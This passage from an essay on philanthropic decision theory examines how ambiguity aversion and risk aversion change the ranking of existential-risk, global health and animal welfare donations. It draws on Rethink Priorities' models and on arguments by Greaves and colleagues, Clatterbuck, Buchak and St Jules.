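The model combines the estimates with what Duffy calls ambiguity aversion functions. Her summary says that they give disproportionate weight to the worst estimates, and leaves the formulas to the full report and its code. Rank weighting is a simple way to get this effect. The donor puts her estimates in order from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, and calculates

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

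where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one estimate to the next. For the $1 million pandemic gift, with estimates of −2, 0, 1, 5 and 46 billionths, she might use weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each divided by 15:

(5 × −2 + 4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 46) ÷ 15 = 49 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.3.

The steeper the weights, the more averse the donor is to ambiguity:

| Weights, from worst estimate to best | Value of the gift (billionths) |
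|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.3 |
| 25, 16, 9, 4, 1 | 0.5 |
| 125, 64, 27, 8, 1 | −0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2 |

Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest estimate gives maximin. Weights between these extremes take every estimate into account, which is an advantage over α-maximin. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because the weights depend only on the order of the estimates. The highest estimate still has some influence, though. With the second set of weights, doubling it from 46 to 92 raises the value from 3.3 to 6.3.

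With only a few estimates, rank weighting has the same problem as the mean. If the donor splits her most optimistic row into two nearly identical ones, with estimates of 43.7 and 46, and uses weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rank-weighted value roughly doubles, from 3.3 to 6.7.

A simulation avoids this because the number of draws near a value reflects how likely the donor thinks that value is. The weight can then depend on an estimate's percentile. One possible rule gives an estimate at percentile p a weight of 2 × (1 − p), where p is a fraction. The lowest estimates count almost twice, the median once, and the highest hardly at all. This is equivalent to squaring probabilities, as in Buchak's example of risk avoidance, but here the donor applies it to estimates of her own effect.

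Suppose each of the five estimates for the pandemic gift makes up a fifth of the draws. Under the percentile rule, the gift is worth 1.9 billionths. If the estimate of 46 makes up only 2% of the draws and the other four share the rest equally, the gift is worth −0.3. Maximin gives −2 in both cases.

Rank weighting of simulated draws is also less sensitive than maximin to one terrible estimate. If a new estimate of −50 makes up 0.1% of the draws, the value drops from 1.9 to 1.8, and if it makes up 1%, the value drops to 0.9. Maximin gives −50 in both cases. The value under maximin can also keep falling as the donor runs more simulations, which doesn't happen with rank weighting.

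Like the smooth model, though, this rule needs probabilities, because a donor must decide how likely each value of each input is before running the simulation. It suits a donor who has probabilities but doesn't fully trust them.

### Is the aversion to ambiguity or to failure?

The percentile rule has very different effects on the reliable project and the gamble. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each range in the table is replaced by its midpoint. A success for the gamble then lowers the risk by 100 basis points per $1 billion, and a backfire raises it by 55. Backfires are the lowest 9% of the draws and get 1 − 0.91² = 17.19% of the weight. Successes are the highest 11% and get 0.11² = 1.21%. So the gamble is worth

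0.0121 × 100 − 0.1719 × 55 ≈ −8.2,

although its mean is about +6. The same calculation takes the reliable project only from 7.8 to 6.0.

This result depends on treating success, failure and backfire as separate estimates. If the donor averages over them first, the gamble has a single estimate of about +6 and no spread to be averse to. There would then be a spread only if she was unsure of the 20% or the 55%.

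Duffy seems to keep the possibilities of success and failure separate. Rethink Priorities presents the model as one for donors who are averse to having no impact on the probability of catastrophe, or to raising it. Its results for a campaign for road safety laws also suggest this, because the report attributes the campaign's fall in value under the model to aversion to having no impact. If every estimate had already averaged success with failure, the campaign's 76% chance of failure would lower them all alike, and rank weighting would not penalise the campaign further for it.

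If so, some of what the model treats as ambiguity aversion is a dislike of ordinary risk. A donor who knew for certain that the gamble had a 20% chance of having an effect and a 55% chance of that effect being good would still reject it under the percentile rule. Treating the two kinds of aversion alike isn't necessarily a mistake. Clatterbuck, who worked with Duffy on the report's models, describes an approach in which ambiguity aversion is risk aversion about outcomes, because uncertainty is bad only to the extent that it allows bad results.

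### The gifts compared

Duffy ran each existential risk project with two assumptions about how long its effect on the risk lasts. In the short version, she was 90% confident that it lasts between 100 and 1,000 years, and in the long version between 10,000 and 100,000 years. She compared them with five other uses of the money:

- **Malaria nets**, from the Against Malaria Foundation.
- **Road safety laws** in developing countries, such as rules on helmets or drunk driving.
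- **Cage-free campaigns**, which press companies to stop using eggs from hens in battery cages.
- **Stunning shrimp** before slaughter on farms.
- **Cleaner water for farmed shrimp**, a hypothetical project to reduce harmful levels of ammonia.

She compared animals with people using "welfare ranges". An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, relative to the same difference for a human. Her average estimates for hens were a 90% chance of being sentient and a welfare range of 0.29 if they are. For shrimp, the averages were 40% and 0.44, and she was much less sure of them.

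She corrected the report in November 2023. The original model had overestimated how many farmed shrimp die before slaughter, and fixing this raised the value of stunning from about 30 to 38 DALYs per $1,000. A reader also supplied better figures for the global burden of malaria, but they didn't visibly change the results. The most useful correction was to the summary table, which scores each gift by its order of magnitude. The version still on Rethink Priorities' website drops the decimals, so the two long-lasting existential risk projects score 5 and 4 for a donor with no aversion, which implies that the first is ten times better. The corrected scores are 5.0 and 4.6, which make it about 2.5 times better.

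### The results

Converting the corrected scores back to ordinary numbers gives the following values per $1,000. They are in DALYs averted for a risk-neutral donor and in a weighted equivalent under ambiguity aversion. The values are approximate because the scores have only one or two decimals.

| Gift | No aversion | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk project, long effect | 100,000 | 5,000 | −130,000 |
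| Lower-risk project, long effect | 40,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Higher-risk project, short effect | 1,600 | 50 | −1,300 |
| Lower-risk project, short effect | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Cleaner water for shrimp | 1,500 | 800 | 60 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,300 | 800 | 600 |
| Stunning shrimp | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| Malaria nets | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Road safety laws | 20 | 13 | 8 |

As ambiguity aversion increases, the higher-risk project goes from the best gift in the table to the worst. At the lower level of aversion, it is still worth more than malaria nets, but only an eighth as much as the lower-risk project. So a donor needs only a little ambiguity aversion to switch from the higher-risk project to the lower-risk one, but she needs more before she would rather keep her money than fund the higher-risk project.

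The lower-risk project's value stays positive throughout. If its effect lasts a long time, the project is worth about 1,600 times as much as malaria nets at the higher level of aversion. Ambiguity aversion is therefore not a general argument against trying to reduce existential risk.

A longer-lasting effect doesn't help the higher-risk project. At the higher level of ambiguity aversion, the long version is about a hundred times worse than the short one, because a harmful change in the risk also lasts longer. How the lower-risk project compares with other causes depends on how long its effect lasts. It is worth about half as much as cage-free campaigns if the effect is short, whether or not the donor is averse to ambiguity, but more than them at every level of aversion in the table if the effect is long.

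That comparison also depends on how much a hen's welfare counts. In her second report, Duffy tried a welfare range of 0.01 to 0.04 for hens, which cut the value of cage-free campaigns about fifteenfold, to 73 DALYs per $1,000. At that value, even the short-lived version of the lower-risk project would be more cost-effective than the campaigns.

Animal welfare and global health projects can lose value for the same reason as the gamble. Cleaner water for shrimp is worth 75 times as much as malaria nets to a donor with no aversion, but about four times as much at the higher level of aversion, because in most draws shrimp are not sentient and the money does no good. Malaria nets and road safety laws have nearly the same expected value, but aversion cuts the laws' value by more than half because they usually don't pass. Rethink Priorities concludes that aversion doesn't inherently favour any one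 cause over another.

### Counting only catastrophes averted

Two of the report's other models count only catastrophes actually averted. One of them, which Duffy and Clatterbuck created and call difference-making risk-weighted expected utility, ranks the differences a gift could make from worst to best and gives the worse ones extra weight. Unlike the expected-difference-made model, it ranks the differences actually made, which for an existential risk project are nearly always zero.

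Duffy sets the degree of aversion with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value takes the chance if it is above 1%. Someone with the report's "moderate" level of aversion takes it only above 5%. In reply to a reader, Duffy said she based this level on her own intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than 5%.

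This level of caution sharply reduces the weight of small probabilities. A 5% chance counts as if it were 1%. If the discount raises probabilities to a fixed power, that power must be about 1.54. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe then counts as about 6 in 10 billion, roughly 1/1,700 of its real probability. The chance of causing a catastrophe is at the other end of the ranking, so its weight rises by about half. The gift is therefore worse than nothing unless it is about 2,600 times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one.

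All the existential risk projects, even the lower-risk ones, therefore have negative values at the moderate level. The long version of the lower-risk project falls from 40,000 to about −6,000, while cage-free campaigns are still worth about 600 and malaria nets about 16. According to Rethink Priorities, a donor who requires even a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people would reject every existential risk project in the report.

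The other model uses weighted linear utility, a theory that Bottomley and Williamson set out in 2023. It weights each outcome by its size instead of its rank. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, which covers the data behind two later tools, gives formulas for the weights. The weight on a benefit falls from 1 towards 0 as the benefit gets larger, and the weight on a harm rises from 1 towards 2 as the harm gets larger. If every outcome were ten times larger, a rank-weighted value would also be ten times larger, but under weighted linear utility the donor would also become more cautious. This counts heavily against existential risk projects, because they have the largest outcomes. At the moderate level of risk aversion, they all come out worse than doing nothing. At the highest level Duffy tested, cage-free campaigns do too, because of a small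 chance that they do great harm.

These values are less stable than the others. In the October version, the long-lasting lower-risk project scored −2 under weighted linear utility, meaning a value between −100 and −1,000. In the corrected version it scores −3.8, or about −6,000. Restoring the decimals can't explain the change, and none of the listed corrections concerned existential risk. A new run of the simulation might explain it, since a few very large draws can dominate the total.

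So the lower-risk project is worth funding at both levels of ambiguity aversion if the donor values reducing the probability of catastrophe. But if she counts only catastrophes averted, the project is not worth funding when she moderately dislikes achieving nothing.

### Limits and objections

Rethink Priorities warns that many of the inputs are guesses, so the results show what follows from a set of assumptions, not how cost-effective the gifts are. The model of existential risk is deliberately simple, and Duffy doesn't present its results as her final view or the organisation's. The report assumes that each further dollar does as much good as the last, so its results apply only to small gifts. It considers a single donation at one time, so it can't be used to work out how a donor should divide her money or what she should do over several years. It also leaves out indirect effects, such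 as how saving human lives changes the amount of meat people eat.

Most of these limits affect comparisons between causes more than the contrast between the two existential risk projects. Diminishing returns, for example, would shrink a project's benefits and harms without changing which is larger, as long as both shrink at the same rate. The guessed inputs matter more, because the contrast comes from the chances of success and backfire that Duffy assumed, not from evidence that a real project has a high chance of backfiring. A donor can use the model only after deciding which kind of project hers resembles.

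One commenter on the report pointed out that since 2010 the official DALY weights have measured only health, not wellbeing. Relieving a dying patient's pain can therefore help her a great deal while averting few DALYs. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio between the estimates for, say, cage-free campaigns and malaria nets, but it doesn't affect whether a project raises or lowers the probability of extinction.

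Another reader thought that valuing only catastrophes actually averted was unworkable, because nobody can ever know whether a gift averted one, and donors have to choose beforehand anyway. But the models use the probabilities the donor has before she gives, so she never has to learn the outcome. The stronger objection is that it is hard to see why a donor should care so much about averting a catastrophe herself if she would happily accept the same reduction in risk from someone else.

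The same reader asked whether 100,000 years was too short, if it was meant to be how long civilisation survives after a catastrophe is averted. In the expected-difference-made model, the figure is how long the project keeps affecting the risk, and 100,000 years is extremely generous for that, since few laws or institutions have lasted even 1,000. In the models that count only catastrophes averted, it is the time until some other event would have undone the project's benefit anyway.

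Another objection came from economics. Economists usually explain risk aversion by saying that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. Saving a second life is worth as much as saving the first, so on this view risk aversion makes no sense for lives. This argument works against anyone who justifies caution about lives by analogy with money. But rank weighting changes how much each estimate counts and doesn't require extra lives to be worth less, so a donor who uses it has to defend the weighting directly.

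### What came later

*How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* found no decisive argument for one decision theory over all the others. Rethink Priorities planned to keep calculating expected values and to add two alternatives, weighted linear utility and Buchak's theory, partly to find options that look good under all three. It gave cage-free campaigns as an example of such an option.

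In May 2026 the organisation launched a fund that divides donors' money between global health, animal welfare and the reduction of global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities (2026) lists attitudes to risk among the uncertainties it modelled for the fund. The user guide to the data describes several "risk profiles", of which the organisation uses only a selection in its advice. None of the profiles it describes is the expected-difference-made model, but some of them do a similar job more simply:

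- The "downside critical" profile multiplies every harmful outcome by 5.
- The "upside skeptical" profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls steeply, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.
- The "combined" profile does both.

The downside critical profile lowers the value of the pandemic gift only from 10 to 8.4 when applied to its five estimates. The single negative estimate is small and would have to be 26 times as large to make the gift worthless. The profile affects the gamble from Duffy's second report much more. With the midpoints used above, it lowers the gamble's value from about 6 to −14 and the reliable project's from 7.8 to 6.5. So the contrast between the two kinds of project doesn't depend on rank weighting.

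The upside skeptical profile addresses a different worry, that the best estimates are too good to be true. If a fifth of the draws are 46, the gift's value falls only from 10 to 9.2, because most of those draws are below the 97.5th percentile. If 2% of the draws are 46, the value falls from 1.9 to 1.0. The profile removes rare, extreme successes and leaves harms as they are, so it is closer to a crude form of shrinkage than to ambiguity aversion. It can't make a gift look harmful unless the gift's other outcomes are harmful on average.

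The guide incorrectly states that a stronger setting of weighted linear utility gives bad outcomes less weight, but its own formulas give large harms more weight.

The fund also treats disagreement differently. According to Duffy, its recommendations draw on 14 worldviews with different assumptions about matters such as the value of animals' welfare, and the fund averages the results of nine methods for combining them. Five of the worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, exclude all effects more than 100 years away, on the grounds that nobody can predict them. A donor who agrees can set the weight on later periods to zero in the advanced version of the tool.

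For catastrophic risks, the fund's model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a project that briefly lowers the risk makes it more likely that people are alive in each later year. Duffy acknowledges that the risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly, and regards this as a weakness of the model. She would also like to discount effects more heavily the further in the future they are, but doesn't think anyone has a good sense of how large the discount should be beyond 500 years.

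## Ambiguity about one's own effect or about the state of the world

A donor who applies maximin to the effect of her gift is averse to ambiguity about what she achieves, which Greaves and colleagues call difference-making ambiguity aversion. She could instead apply maximin to how well the world will go, with her gift as one small part of it. They call this axiological ambiguity aversion, though "world-directed" is a plainer name. Two donors with the same beliefs can give to different causes if one applies maximin to her own effect and the other applies it to how well the world will go.

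### One rule, two answers

Suppose a donor takes two probability functions seriously. Under function A, the baseline risk is 20%, and her gift lowers it by 10 billionths. Under function B, the baseline risk is 1% and the gift achieves nothing, perhaps because the danger it addresses isn't real. She could instead give the money to a clinic, which does the same good under both functions, worth 4 billionths of the value of the future.

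If the future is worth 1 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, a world with a 20% risk is worth 0.8 and a world with a 1% risk is worth 0.99. The options then compare as follows:

| Option | Under A | Under B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, judged by its effect (billionths) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic, judged by its effect (billionths) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gift, judged by the world's value | 0.8 + 10 billionths | 0.99 | 0.8 + 10 billionths |
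| Clinic, judged by the world's value | 0.8 + 4 billionths | 0.99 + 4 billionths | 0.8 + 4 billionths |

If she applies maximin to her own effect, she should choose the clinic, because it adds at least 4 billionths and the gift might add nothing. If she applies it to the value of the world, she should give to reduce the risk. The world is worst under A whichever option she chooses, and under A the gift adds 10 billionths and the clinic adds 4.

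The two baselines differ by 0.19, or 190 million billionths. No gift she can afford will make up that difference, so under world-directed maximin she always uses function A and chooses the option that does the most good there. Under maximin over her own effect, she ignores the baselines and judges each option by the function under which it achieves least.

Milder aversion to ambiguity also pushes in opposite directions, depending on how the donor judges the gift. Under α-maximin, with a weight of w on the lowest estimate and 1 − w on the highest, the gift is worth 10 × (1 − w) billionths if she judges it by its effect. If she judges by the value of the world, the lowest estimate comes from A and the highest from B, so the gift adds 10 × w billionths.

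| Weight on the lowest estimate (w) | Gift, judged by its effect | What the gift adds to the world's value | Clinic, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

A donor who judges by effect prefers the gift if w is below 0.6, and one who judges by the world's value prefers it if w is above 0.4. So in this example, the more averse a donor is to ambiguity about the world, the more she should favour reducing the risk.

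The gift makes the value of the world slightly less ambiguous. Without it, that value could be 0.8 or 0.99. The gift raises the lower figure by 10 billionths and leaves the higher one unchanged. The clinic raises both figures equally, so it doesn't change the ambiguity. Greaves and colleagues argue that the risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to expect projects against it to add to that ambiguity rather than reduce it.

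Rethink Priorities lists aversion to the worst states of the world separately from aversion to ambiguity. Its expected-difference-made model applies ambiguity aversion to what a project changes, so the steep fall of its higher-risk project is relevant to donors who dislike ambiguity about their own effect, but isn't guidance for donors concerned with the state of the world itself.

### When the two agree

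If the baseline is the same under every probability function, the value of the world is a constant plus the donor's effect, and both versions of maximin rank her options identically. Buchak's comparison of three programmes holds the baseline fixed, so it can't distinguish between the two versions. The versions also agree if one option is better under every function.

They can also agree on the clinic. Suppose the gift achieves nothing under A and removes 10 billionths under B. Its lowest effect is still zero, and it now adds nothing under A, the world that a world-directed donor worries about. The result depends on whether the gift does more when the baseline risk is high.

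There is some reason to think it does, because a project that removes 1% of a risk reduces a large risk by more than a small one. The five sets of assumptions for the $1 million pandemic gift follow this pattern. Four put the baseline risk at 1%, and the fifth, which gives the estimate of 46 billionths, puts it at 2%. If everything else about the world is the same in all five, the 2% row describes the worst world. Under maximin, the gift is then worth −2 billionths if the donor judges it by its effect, and 46 billionths if she judges it by the value of the world.

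The world-directed donor is hardly cautious in the ordinary sense. She now ignores every row in which the gift is useless or harmful, and relies entirely on the most favorable estimate of its effect because that estimate happens to be paired with the most pessimistic baseline. If she adds a row with a baseline of 3% and a severe backfire, the gift's effect in that row is −6 billionths, and she should keep her money under both versions of maximin.

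The baseline risk may also be high for reasons that make it hard to reduce. If pandemics are dangerous because governments are incompetent, a project that depends on governments will do least where the danger is greatest. Suppose a donor takes seriously the possibility that humanity is nearly certain to go extinct whatever anyone does. Under world-directed maximin, the donor should judge every gift by what it achieves in that world, and would therefore choose the clinic again.

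The calculation also assumes that survival is better than extinction. Suppose the donor includes a function under which survival would bring so much suffering that it is worth −1, with extinction still worth 0. If the baseline risk of extinction is 1%, the expected value under that function is −0.99, the lowest in the set, and reducing the risk lowers it further. Some philosophers make a related argument that people who choose for others should defer to the others' attitude to risk, or be cautious if they don't know it. They think this caution counts against preventing extinction because so much could go wrong if humanity survives. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to the claim that respect for future people requires this caution. A donor can also reject the conclusion by denying that such a future is plausible enough to include, but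 her answer then depends on what she leaves out of the set.

### Whether the effort is needed and whether it is enough

Mogensen's *Long-termism for risk averse altruists* asks whether risk-averse people should be more or less willing to try to influence the distant future. A later model builds on Mogensen's unpublished work but considers ambiguity instead of risk. In this model, an altruist chooses between a near-term project worth 1 and an effort to prevent an existential catastrophe. A future without a catastrophe is worth 100. The payoffs measure the value of the whole world, not the altruist's contribution to it.

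Suppose that the effort is certain to be enough but may turn out to be unnecessary:

| Choice | A catastrophe was coming | No catastrophe was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term project | 1 | 101 |
| Prevention | 100 | 100 |

Prevention guarantees 100, so it involves no ambiguity. The near-term project leaves everything to the unknown chance that a catastrophe was coming.

Now suppose that a catastrophe is certain without the effort, and that the effort may not be enough:

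| Choice | Prevention would work | Prevention would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term project | 1 | 1 |
| Prevention | 100 | 0 |

Here the near-term project is the unambiguous option.

Let p be the probability of the left-hand column in either table, and suppose it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. If the effort is sufficient but perhaps unnecessary, prevention is worth 100 and the near-term project is worth 101 − 100p, which ranges from 96 to 100.9, so a donor using maximin chooses prevention. If the effort is necessary but perhaps insufficient, the near-term project is worth 1 and prevention is worth 100p, which ranges from 0.1 to 5, so the same donor chooses the near-term project. If p were known, a donor who maximises expected value would choose prevention in both cases whenever p was above 1%. An ambiguity-averse donor treats the cases differently because the worst value of p is 5% in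 the first and 0.1% in the second.

The difference disappears if the altruist cares about her own effect. When the effort is sufficient, doing nothing leaves the world at 0 if a catastrophe was coming and at 100 if it wasn't. Subtracting these baselines from the payoffs gives the near-term project an effect of 1 in both columns, and prevention an effect of 100 or 0. When the effort is necessary, doing nothing leaves the world at 0 in both columns, and her effects are the same four numbers. So if she applies maximin to her own effect, she chooses the near-term project in both cases, whether prevention might have no effect because the world is already safe or because she can't save it.

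In a more general version, the catastrophe may happen whatever she does, happen only if she doesn't act, or not happen in any case. The near-term project is then worth 1, 1 and 101, respectively, and prevention is worth 0, 100 and 100. World-directed maximin compares the lowest probability of a good future if she acts with the lowest probability if she doesn't. She should choose prevention if acting raises that figure by more than one percentage point, since the near-term project is worth a hundredth of a good future. The same test applies to the donor with functions A and B. Her gift raises the lowest probability of survival, which is 80% without it, by 10 billionths, more than the 4 billionths the clinic is worth.

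Neither the sufficient case nor the necessary case should decide whether ambiguity aversion favours near-term projects in practice. The sufficient case leaves out a donor's doubts about what she can achieve, and the necessary case leaves out her doubts about the baseline. The argument for near-term projects is that nobody can be sure an effort will be enough, while some efforts do look indispensable. But a single donor's money is indispensable only if humanity is certain to be ruined without it, which hardly anyone believes. A donor who puts the baseline risk between 1% and 20% thinks that humanity will probably survive without her, and she is unsure both how much help it needs and how much she can give.

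### Two donors and two urns

Greaves and colleagues think that difference-making ambiguity aversion can't express pure benevolence. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. Two such people who agree about what is good have the same aim. If each instead wants her own contribution to be unambiguous, their aims differ, because each is concerned with a different person's contribution.

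The main argument against this kind of aversion in Greaves and colleagues' 2024 *Philosophical Studies* paper uses Ellsberg's urns. Someone will draw one ball from the known urn, which is half red and half black, and one from the unknown urn. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, while one on the unknown urn does slightly more good, equal to saving 10 + x lives.

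If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, because the ball is either black or red, so together they are certain to save 10 + x lives. If both choose the known urn, exactly one of them again wins, but together they are certain to save only 10 lives. The unknown urn is therefore better for the people in danger, whatever colour comes up.

But each donor, looking only at the lives she will save herself, sees an ambiguous bet. Suppose both think that the chance of winning on the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under α-maximin, that bet is worth

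(10 + x) × (0.6 − 0.2w),

and the bet on the known urn is worth 5. With x = 0.5, each donor prefers the known urn if w is above about 0.62. They save 10 lives when they could have been certain of saving the equivalent of 10.5. At w = 1, which is maximin, they would both refuse the unknown urn for any bonus below 2.5 lives.

Suppose that both apply maximin to the total number of lives saved, still with x = 0.5. If Rochana bets on the unknown urn, Bussaba can guarantee a total of 10.5 by doing the same. If Bussaba bets on the known urn instead, the expected total is somewhere between 9.2 and 11.3, so she should bet on the unknown urn. But if Rochana bets on the known urn, Bussaba should do the same, for the same reason, which guarantees a total of 10. World-directed donors can therefore also end up with the worse result, if each expects the other to bet on the known urn. They could avoid this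 by talking to each other. Talking wouldn't help donors who care about their own effects, because each of them prefers the known urn whatever the other does.

Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat. It occurs when people share the same beliefs about the facts, and every stable combination of their choices is certain to turn out no better, and possibly worse, than some other combination open to them. A combination is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if nobody would want to change her own choice given what the others are doing. Strong collective defeat can't happen when everyone maximises expected value with the same beliefs and the same view of what is good, because the combination with the highest expected value is then stable.

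The urn example has parallels in philanthropy. Suppose scientists know that exactly one of two vaccine designs will work, but have little idea which. Two donors could fund one each and be sure of a vaccine. If each is averse to ambiguity about her own effect, both may prefer to buy masks instead. But funding both designs guarantees a vaccine only because the two projects are so closely linked. With most pairs of projects, both might fail, so collective defeat is more useful for showing what an attitude amounts to than for predicting how much good donors will lose by having it.

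This test isn't conclusive either. Greaves and colleagues describe two people, Hong and Liu, who care only about the total number of lives saved. Liu is neutral towards risk and Hong is averse to it. In a pair of choices that depends on a coin toss, both choose B, although more people would be saved if both chose A, whether the coin lands heads or tails. They defeat their shared aim despite having the same beliefs. Greaves and colleagues see two ways to keep their argument. Perhaps benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, so that Hong or Liu isn't purely benevolent. Or perhaps the definition of collective defeat should exclude cases in which people merely fail to coordinate their degrees of aversion. The second option looks rather convenient, but they do have a reason for it. Hong and Liu could remove the problem by settling on one degree of aversion, while Bussaba and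 Rochana already have the same degree and still defeat their shared aim.

In a talk on her work with colleagues, Greaves mentions another reason for doubt. The total would be higher only if both donors chose differently, and neither can bring that about alone. Someone might therefore deny that the result shows any fault in either donor's benevolence.

### An objection that doesn't carry over

Greaves and colleagues have a second argument against donors who are averse to *risk* in the difference they make, and it doesn't involve other people's choices. A fair coin decides how good the world will be:

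| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A produces an outcome worth 10 or 20, and option B produces one worth 10 or 20 + x, where x is small and positive. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so B stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + x. A donor who weights those differences by squaring probabilities values A at 10 and B at 0.25 × (20 + x), so she prefers A whenever x is below 20.

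Greaves and colleagues concede that ambiguity aversion need not lead to this mistake. Under any one probability function, an ambiguity-averse donor calculates the expected difference she makes by subtracting the same expected baseline from every option. This can't change which of two options is higher, so an option that dominates another under every function still ranks higher under α-maximin. In the talk, Greaves suggests that difference-making ambiguity aversion may therefore be easier to defend than difference-making risk aversion.

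A donor can rely on this concession only if she averages over success and failure before applying her rule. If she keeps them separate, as Duffy's model seems to do, she may choose an option that is dominated in the same way as A.

### The wish to have done something oneself

Many people still prefer to be sure of having an effect themselves, even after they understand these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such people want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves children's lives by paying for bednets has done something significant, whereas if she pays for work to prevent extinction and it makes no difference, her sacrifice was in one sense for nothing.

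That wish can lead to strange hopes. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who is on his way to help after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 people and 1 will die. Someone who always prefers to make a bigger difference should hope that the disaster is severe. By the same logic, the donor with functions A and B should hope that the baseline risk is 20%, since her gift is useless otherwise. These hopes are harmless, because Jon can't choose the size of the landslide and the donor can't choose the baseline risk. But if Jon were ill, he would not hope that his illness was severe so that treatment could give him back more years.

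Greaves and colleagues don't claim that only benevolence is morally relevant, so they leave room for a donor who openly cares about her own role. They object that most people who want to make a difference want to do so *by being benevolent*, and that it is inconsistent to find meaning in a benevolent project while choosing in a way that works against it.

Clatterbuck defends aversion to risk in the difference one makes, and parts of her defence also apply to ambiguity. She points out that people have the same reaction to other people's gifts. If a philanthropist moves millions from child malnutrition to insect farms, thinking there is only a 1% chance that insects are sentient, an onlooker may well object that the money is almost certainly achieving nothing. The gift doesn't make the onlooker's own life any less meaningful, which is a good reason to doubt that the preference is always a form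 of vanity. It doesn't explain why the onlooker should care more about whether the money achieved something than about how the children and the insects fare, although Clatterbuck suggests that actually causing good, or things getting better, may be valuable in itself.

Her more modest, practical defence is that people usually know far more about what their gifts change than about how good the world will be, so they might do best by concentrating on what they know. This is sensible when the rest of the world doesn't affect which option is better, but in the clinic example it does. World-directed maximin only requires the donor to know which of her probability functions describes the worst world, not to predict how good the world will be.

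### An effect compared with what?

An effect is a difference from some default, usually doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept this comparison only for the sake of argument, and St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects to it outright. A consequentialist judges actions only by their consequences, and so has no reason to treat inaction as special. A donor who is averse to risk in her own effect does treat it as special, which St Jules compares to trying to keep one's hands clean. The paper is mainly about risk, but St Jules says some of its arguments also apply to ambiguity.

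Suppose that acting and doing nothing both have accidental, unpredictable effects on the weather. In one state of the world, a tornado strikes unless the donor acts, and in the other it strikes only if she does. Let a tornado be worth 0 and no tornado 1, and suppose the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected value of the world is between 0.4 and 0.6 whether she acts or not, so world-directed maximin ranks the two options equally. But the expected effect of acting is between −0.2 and 0.2, so maximin over her own effect favors doing nothing, although acting is no more likely to do harm than not acting. Any real donation could have thousands of such side effects.

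Another argument concerns attempts to change what other people do. Suppose a foundation has a plan whose effect on existential risk could be anything from adding 20 billionths to removing 30, and a donor could persuade it to fund a project that is certain to remove 6 instead. If the foundation uses maximin over its own effect, it should welcome the advice, since 6 is better than −20 (counting risk removed as positive). But if the donor says nothing, the foundation will carry out its plan. Her effect if she persuades it would therefore be between 6 − 30 = −24 and 6 + 20 = 26 billionths, compared with 0 if she says nothing, so under the same rule she should say nothing. The two reach opposite conclusions about the same money, although they share every belief and are equally cautious.

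St Jules also proposes repairs. One is to calculate the value of acting with inaction as the default, then subtract the value of inaction with acting as the default. If a donor does this with maximin, the value of a gift becomes its lowest estimate plus its highest, which for the pandemic gift is −2 + 46 = 44. This sum is twice the midpoint, so she ranks gifts by α-maximin with w = 0.5 and is no longer averse to ambiguity.

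Another fix is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that the donor compares the worst case if she acts with the worst case if she doesn't. The tornado then makes no difference. But she is no longer tracking what she changed in each possible world, and St Jules admits that this loses some of the appeal of thinking about differences. Other versions replace inaction as the baseline with a random choice among the options, or use each option as the baseline in turn. The ranking of two gifts can then depend on whether a third is available. St Jules can accept this where there is a good explanation for it, but others will see it as a sign that the method is flawed.

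### One donor or all of them

Buchak distinguishes two ways of thinking about charity. A donor can ask what good she can do with her money, taking everyone else's gifts as given, or she can ask what good "we" can do with ours, starting from the world without any of those gifts.

Collective thinking solves the urn problem. If Bussaba and Rochana are averse to ambiguity about the lives they save together, they both choose the unknown urn and are sure of saving the equivalent of 10 + x lives. Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat can't occur within a group whose members are averse to risk in their joint effect. They then ask why the group should include only those two people rather than everyone, and expect that question to lead back to ordinary benevolence.

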